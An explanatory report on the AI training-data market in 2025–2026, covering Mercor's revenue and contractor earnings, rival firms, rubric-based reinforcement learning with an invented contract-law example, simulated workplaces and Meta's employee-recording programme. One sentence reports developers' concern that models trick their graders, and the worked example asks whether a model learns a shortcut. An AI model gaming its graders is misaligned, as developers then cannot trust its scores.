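Mercor, a San Francisco company, began in 2023 as a recruitment service for programmers. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, announced in November 2026 that it had made $250 million in gross sales in its latest month, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. The company's headline figure of $3 billion a year is that month multiplied by 12. Sacra's *Mercor* estimates that the same annualised figure was $760 million at the end of 2025. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that actual sales in the first half of 2026 were $614 million, about 91% of which came from companies that make large general-purpose models.

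Contractors receive about two-thirds of the revenue, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same documents. That comes to about $2.3 million a day for the first half of the year. In *When you go from $2 million a month*, two Mercor engineers similarly report payments of over $2 million a day to more than 30,000 contractors active each week (Brazeal and Shimozawa, 2026).

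The average contractor therefore earned about $470 a week. Experts can earn up to $100 an hour, according to Мінфін's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Business Insider. At that rate, $470 is less than five hours' pay, so most contractors must work part-time or earn much less. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), Foody claims a network of more than five million experts, but 30,000 people would be only 0.6% of it.

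Mercor's competitors are also large. Handshake passed $1 billion in annualised gross revenue in 2026, and Micro1 grew from $100 million to $500 million in eight months, according to Inc. Russia. Micro1's net revenue was $150–200 million, which implies it paid out 60–70% of its gross revenue. Scale AI earned more than $1.4 billion in revenue in 2024, but Meta has since absorbed most of the company, according to SemiAnalysis. Forbes estimates that Surge AI is worth about $24 billion, though a valuation reflects investors' expectations as well as current sales.

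Business Insider interviewed more than 60 data workers, some of whom made thousands of dollars a month but found the work monotonous and chaotic. Brazeal and Shimozawa write that some of the disorder at Mercor came from project leads recording finished tasks in a spreadsheet and issuing bonuses by hand. A contractor could lose money because someone forgot a bonus or mistyped the amount.

### From labels to rubrics and audits

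Developers are moving from buying simple labels to buying complete tasks with a way of scoring them. Snorkel AI, which sells finished datasets and training environments, increased its annualised revenue from about $20 million to over $350 million in a year, according to CNA's *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*. Its experts devise scenarios, tasks and rubrics, while AI does much of the quality checking. In 2025, Mercor was already moving from academic recruits to professionals who write rubrics, according to TBPN Digest's *Mercor hits $500M ARR run rate in 17 months* (2025).

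| Form | Examples of what developers buy | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Engineers' past repairs to code | Unclear |
| Labels | Ratings of model answers, grades for sample slides | Probably a shrinking share |
| Verifiers and rubrics | Grading criteria, tests, copies of office software | Growing |
| Audits | Tests of whether an AI agent meets a company's standards | Growing, especially outside AI companies |

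These directions are rough because the firms sell several forms together. Snorkel's growth also started from a low base because it only launched its data service in September 2025.

The demand for audits may last longer than AI developers' need for training data. Foody distinguishes knowing how to do a task from knowing how a particular company does it. For example, a bank's loan officers know which exceptions the bank allows, which are not in the public material used to train models. Mercor expects AI developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, with the rest coming from start-ups and large companies. Mercor made this forecast for investors, who have reason to worry about its dependence on a few customers.

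### One legal task from start to finish

ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* explains how a data firm might teach a model to make good slides. The firm builds a copy of PowerPoint, hires consultants and designers to write a rubric, and sells both to the developer. The developer then trains its model with them until its scores improve. A legal task can follow similar steps, as in this invented example.

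A data firm asks a lawyer for a contract problem that models often get wrong. She invents a café owner who wants to leave a five-year agreement with a coffee supplier. The agreement allows the owner to leave after three late deliveries in six months, if she gives notice within 30 days of the third. Deliveries were late on 12 January, 3 March and 20 May. The owner emailed the supplier on 1 June to say she was leaving, and on 10 June she asked whether she was free of the agreement. The lawyer puts the difficulty in an appendix, under which notice counts only if sent by registered post.

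Her reference answer is that the owner has the right to leave but has not yet used it, and should send a registered letter by 19 June. The lawyer then writes the rubric:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains that the late deliveries give the owner a right to leave | 6 |
| Recognises that the email does not count as notice | 8 |
| Tells her to send a registered letter by 19 June | 4 |
| Asks whether the supplier disputes any of the dates | 2 |

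A second lawyer tries the task without seeing the answer. He points out that the March delivery was only an hour late and that the contract doesn't define "late". Since competent lawyers could disagree about whether that delivery counts as late, the first lawyer adds a definition. This makes the task easier to grade, but it removes a problem that a real client might bring.

The developer's model makes eight attempts. In six, it tells the owner that her email was enough and gets 6 points out of 20, for a reward of 0.3. In the other two, it finds the appendix and gets 18 points, for a reward of 0.9. Those two are above the average reward of 0.45, so training makes answers like them more likely. A grading model applies the rubric, so neither lawyer has to read the attempts.

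The model might learn to read appendices, or it might learn to tell every client that emails don't count as notice. To find out which, the lawyer can write a second contract that allows notice by email and read some of the highest-scoring answers for both contracts.

Suppose the two lawyers spend a total of eight hours on the task at $100 an hour, and the data firm pays them two-thirds of what it charges the developer. The developer pays $1,200. If the model makes 400 attempts during training, that is $3 per attempt, plus computing costs. One expert review in GDPval costs $86. This difference helps explain why developers would rather buy rubrics than labels.

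### Copies of the workplace

A model learning office work also needs somewhere to practise. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh points out that models have improved more slowly at using computers than at coding, even though anyone can check whether a model ordered the right product online. One reason he gives is that Amazon would block a thousand copies of a model from practising on its real checkout page. Developers therefore need replicas they can reset, as Karpathy's criteria require.

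Several start-ups build such replicas. Deeptune, which Mercor acquired in 2026, spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications, according to Foody. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* that Plato raised $16 million in October to build simulated jobs. For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and start-ups. They found that mathematics and coding environments came first, and that demand for business tasks, such as filing reports and editing spreadsheets, was now growing. A leading concern was that models find ways to trick the graders.

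Estimates of spending differ widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* puts Anthropic's spending at tens of millions of dollars a year, likely to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even a fivefold increase from $90 million would reach only $450 million. Neither figure establishes what Anthropic spent, because the higher one was a plan under discussion and the lower one covers only environments for coding and computer use.

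Spending on simulated workplaces can also overstate the demand for professional knowledge. SemiAnalysis describes much of the work of building them as routine software engineering, such as copying existing websites. An AI developer who buys a simulated accounting office may be paying mainly for programmers and need an accountant only to write the tasks and check that the bookkeeping is realistic.

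### Recording employees at work

Farboodi and colleagues expected ordinary work to replace paid data labelling eventually. According to the Reuters report *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (Khaleej Times, 2026), Meta began installing software in April 2026 to collect data from its US employees' ordinary work. The software records mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work applications and takes occasional screenshots. Meta wanted examples of basic actions that its models performed poorly, such as choosing from dropdown menus.

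In a separate memo, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, described a more ambitious aim, in which agents would do most of the work and employees would direct and review them. The agents would learn from the cases where employees felt the need to intervene. An employee who corrected an agent well would therefore help make the next correction unnecessary, an example of the "codifier's curse".

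More than 1,500 employees signed a petition against the recording. Meta responded in June by letting them pause it for up to 30 minutes or ask for an exemption (Entrepreneur, *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees*). Later that month it suspended the programme (Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*) after an engineer discovered that people across the company could see the collected data, including private conversations. Meta has not said whether it ever used the data to train a model (Mathur, 2026, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*).

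Such recordings can supply many demonstrations, but no evaluations of them. Meta's employees supplied their expertise to the programme as part of their normal jobs, so data firms' revenues don't reflect all the expertise that developers collect.

### Why programmers are still in demand

Developers pay for expert help even in programming, where automatic checks are good. Coding is one of Snorkel's biggest areas of demand. ChinaTalk reports that data firms also spend heavily on companies' private code, including old bugs and engineers' fixes. Developers can turn this material into training tasks like those in SWE-bench.

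With a good verifier, AI developers need programmers less for grading each attempt and more for supplying difficult problems, because a model can practise on each problem many times. Developers also need rubrics for the qualities that tests miss, and Mercor's professionals were writing these in fields including production software.

How much developers spend on a profession's expertise doesn't reliably show how much models need it. Developers may spend heavily because the expertise is easy to turn into training, and they may buy little policy advice because nobody knows how to score it, even though models have much to learn from good advisers.

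Developers also buy expert work for testing. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* examines 29 benchmarks and counts an occupation as covered if at least five test questions match one of its tasks. The benchmarks cover 29 of 36 computing and mathematics occupations but only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Testing has therefore concentrated on work that is relatively easy to check. Mercor sells evaluations, so it benefits from pointing out gaps, but the difference between the two groups is large.

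Competition could also raise purchases, since a developer might buy a dataset mainly because its rivals have it. Micro1 can sell some datasets to several customers, with gross margins of 80–90%, and ChinaTalk estimates that American firms sell about $500 million of data to Chinese AI developers. Purchases of expert-written rubrics also don't prove that cheaper alternatives wouldn't work, since model-written rubrics have improved training too.

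### Whether automation has reduced demand

A better test would track purchases in one field before and after an automatic check became available. So far, the evidence of replacement is limited to particular tasks. Micro1 now generates some video descriptions without human help, and AI has taken over much of the quality checking at Snorkel. The firms' total revenue has still kept growing, but that could hide a decline in one field, such as school mathematics, if sales in law or finance rose faster.

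Snorkel's chief executive, Alex Ratner, expects all useful training data to need both some human input and automated methods for the foreseeable future. He sells data made this way, so his prediction is not independent evidence. The prediction could be true even if experts spent much less time on each dataset.

Mercor's own forecasts point in that direction. It expects its gross margin to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030, so direct costs, mostly payments to contractors, would fall from 67% of revenue to 44%. Total payments to contractors could still increase if revenue grew by more than about 50%.
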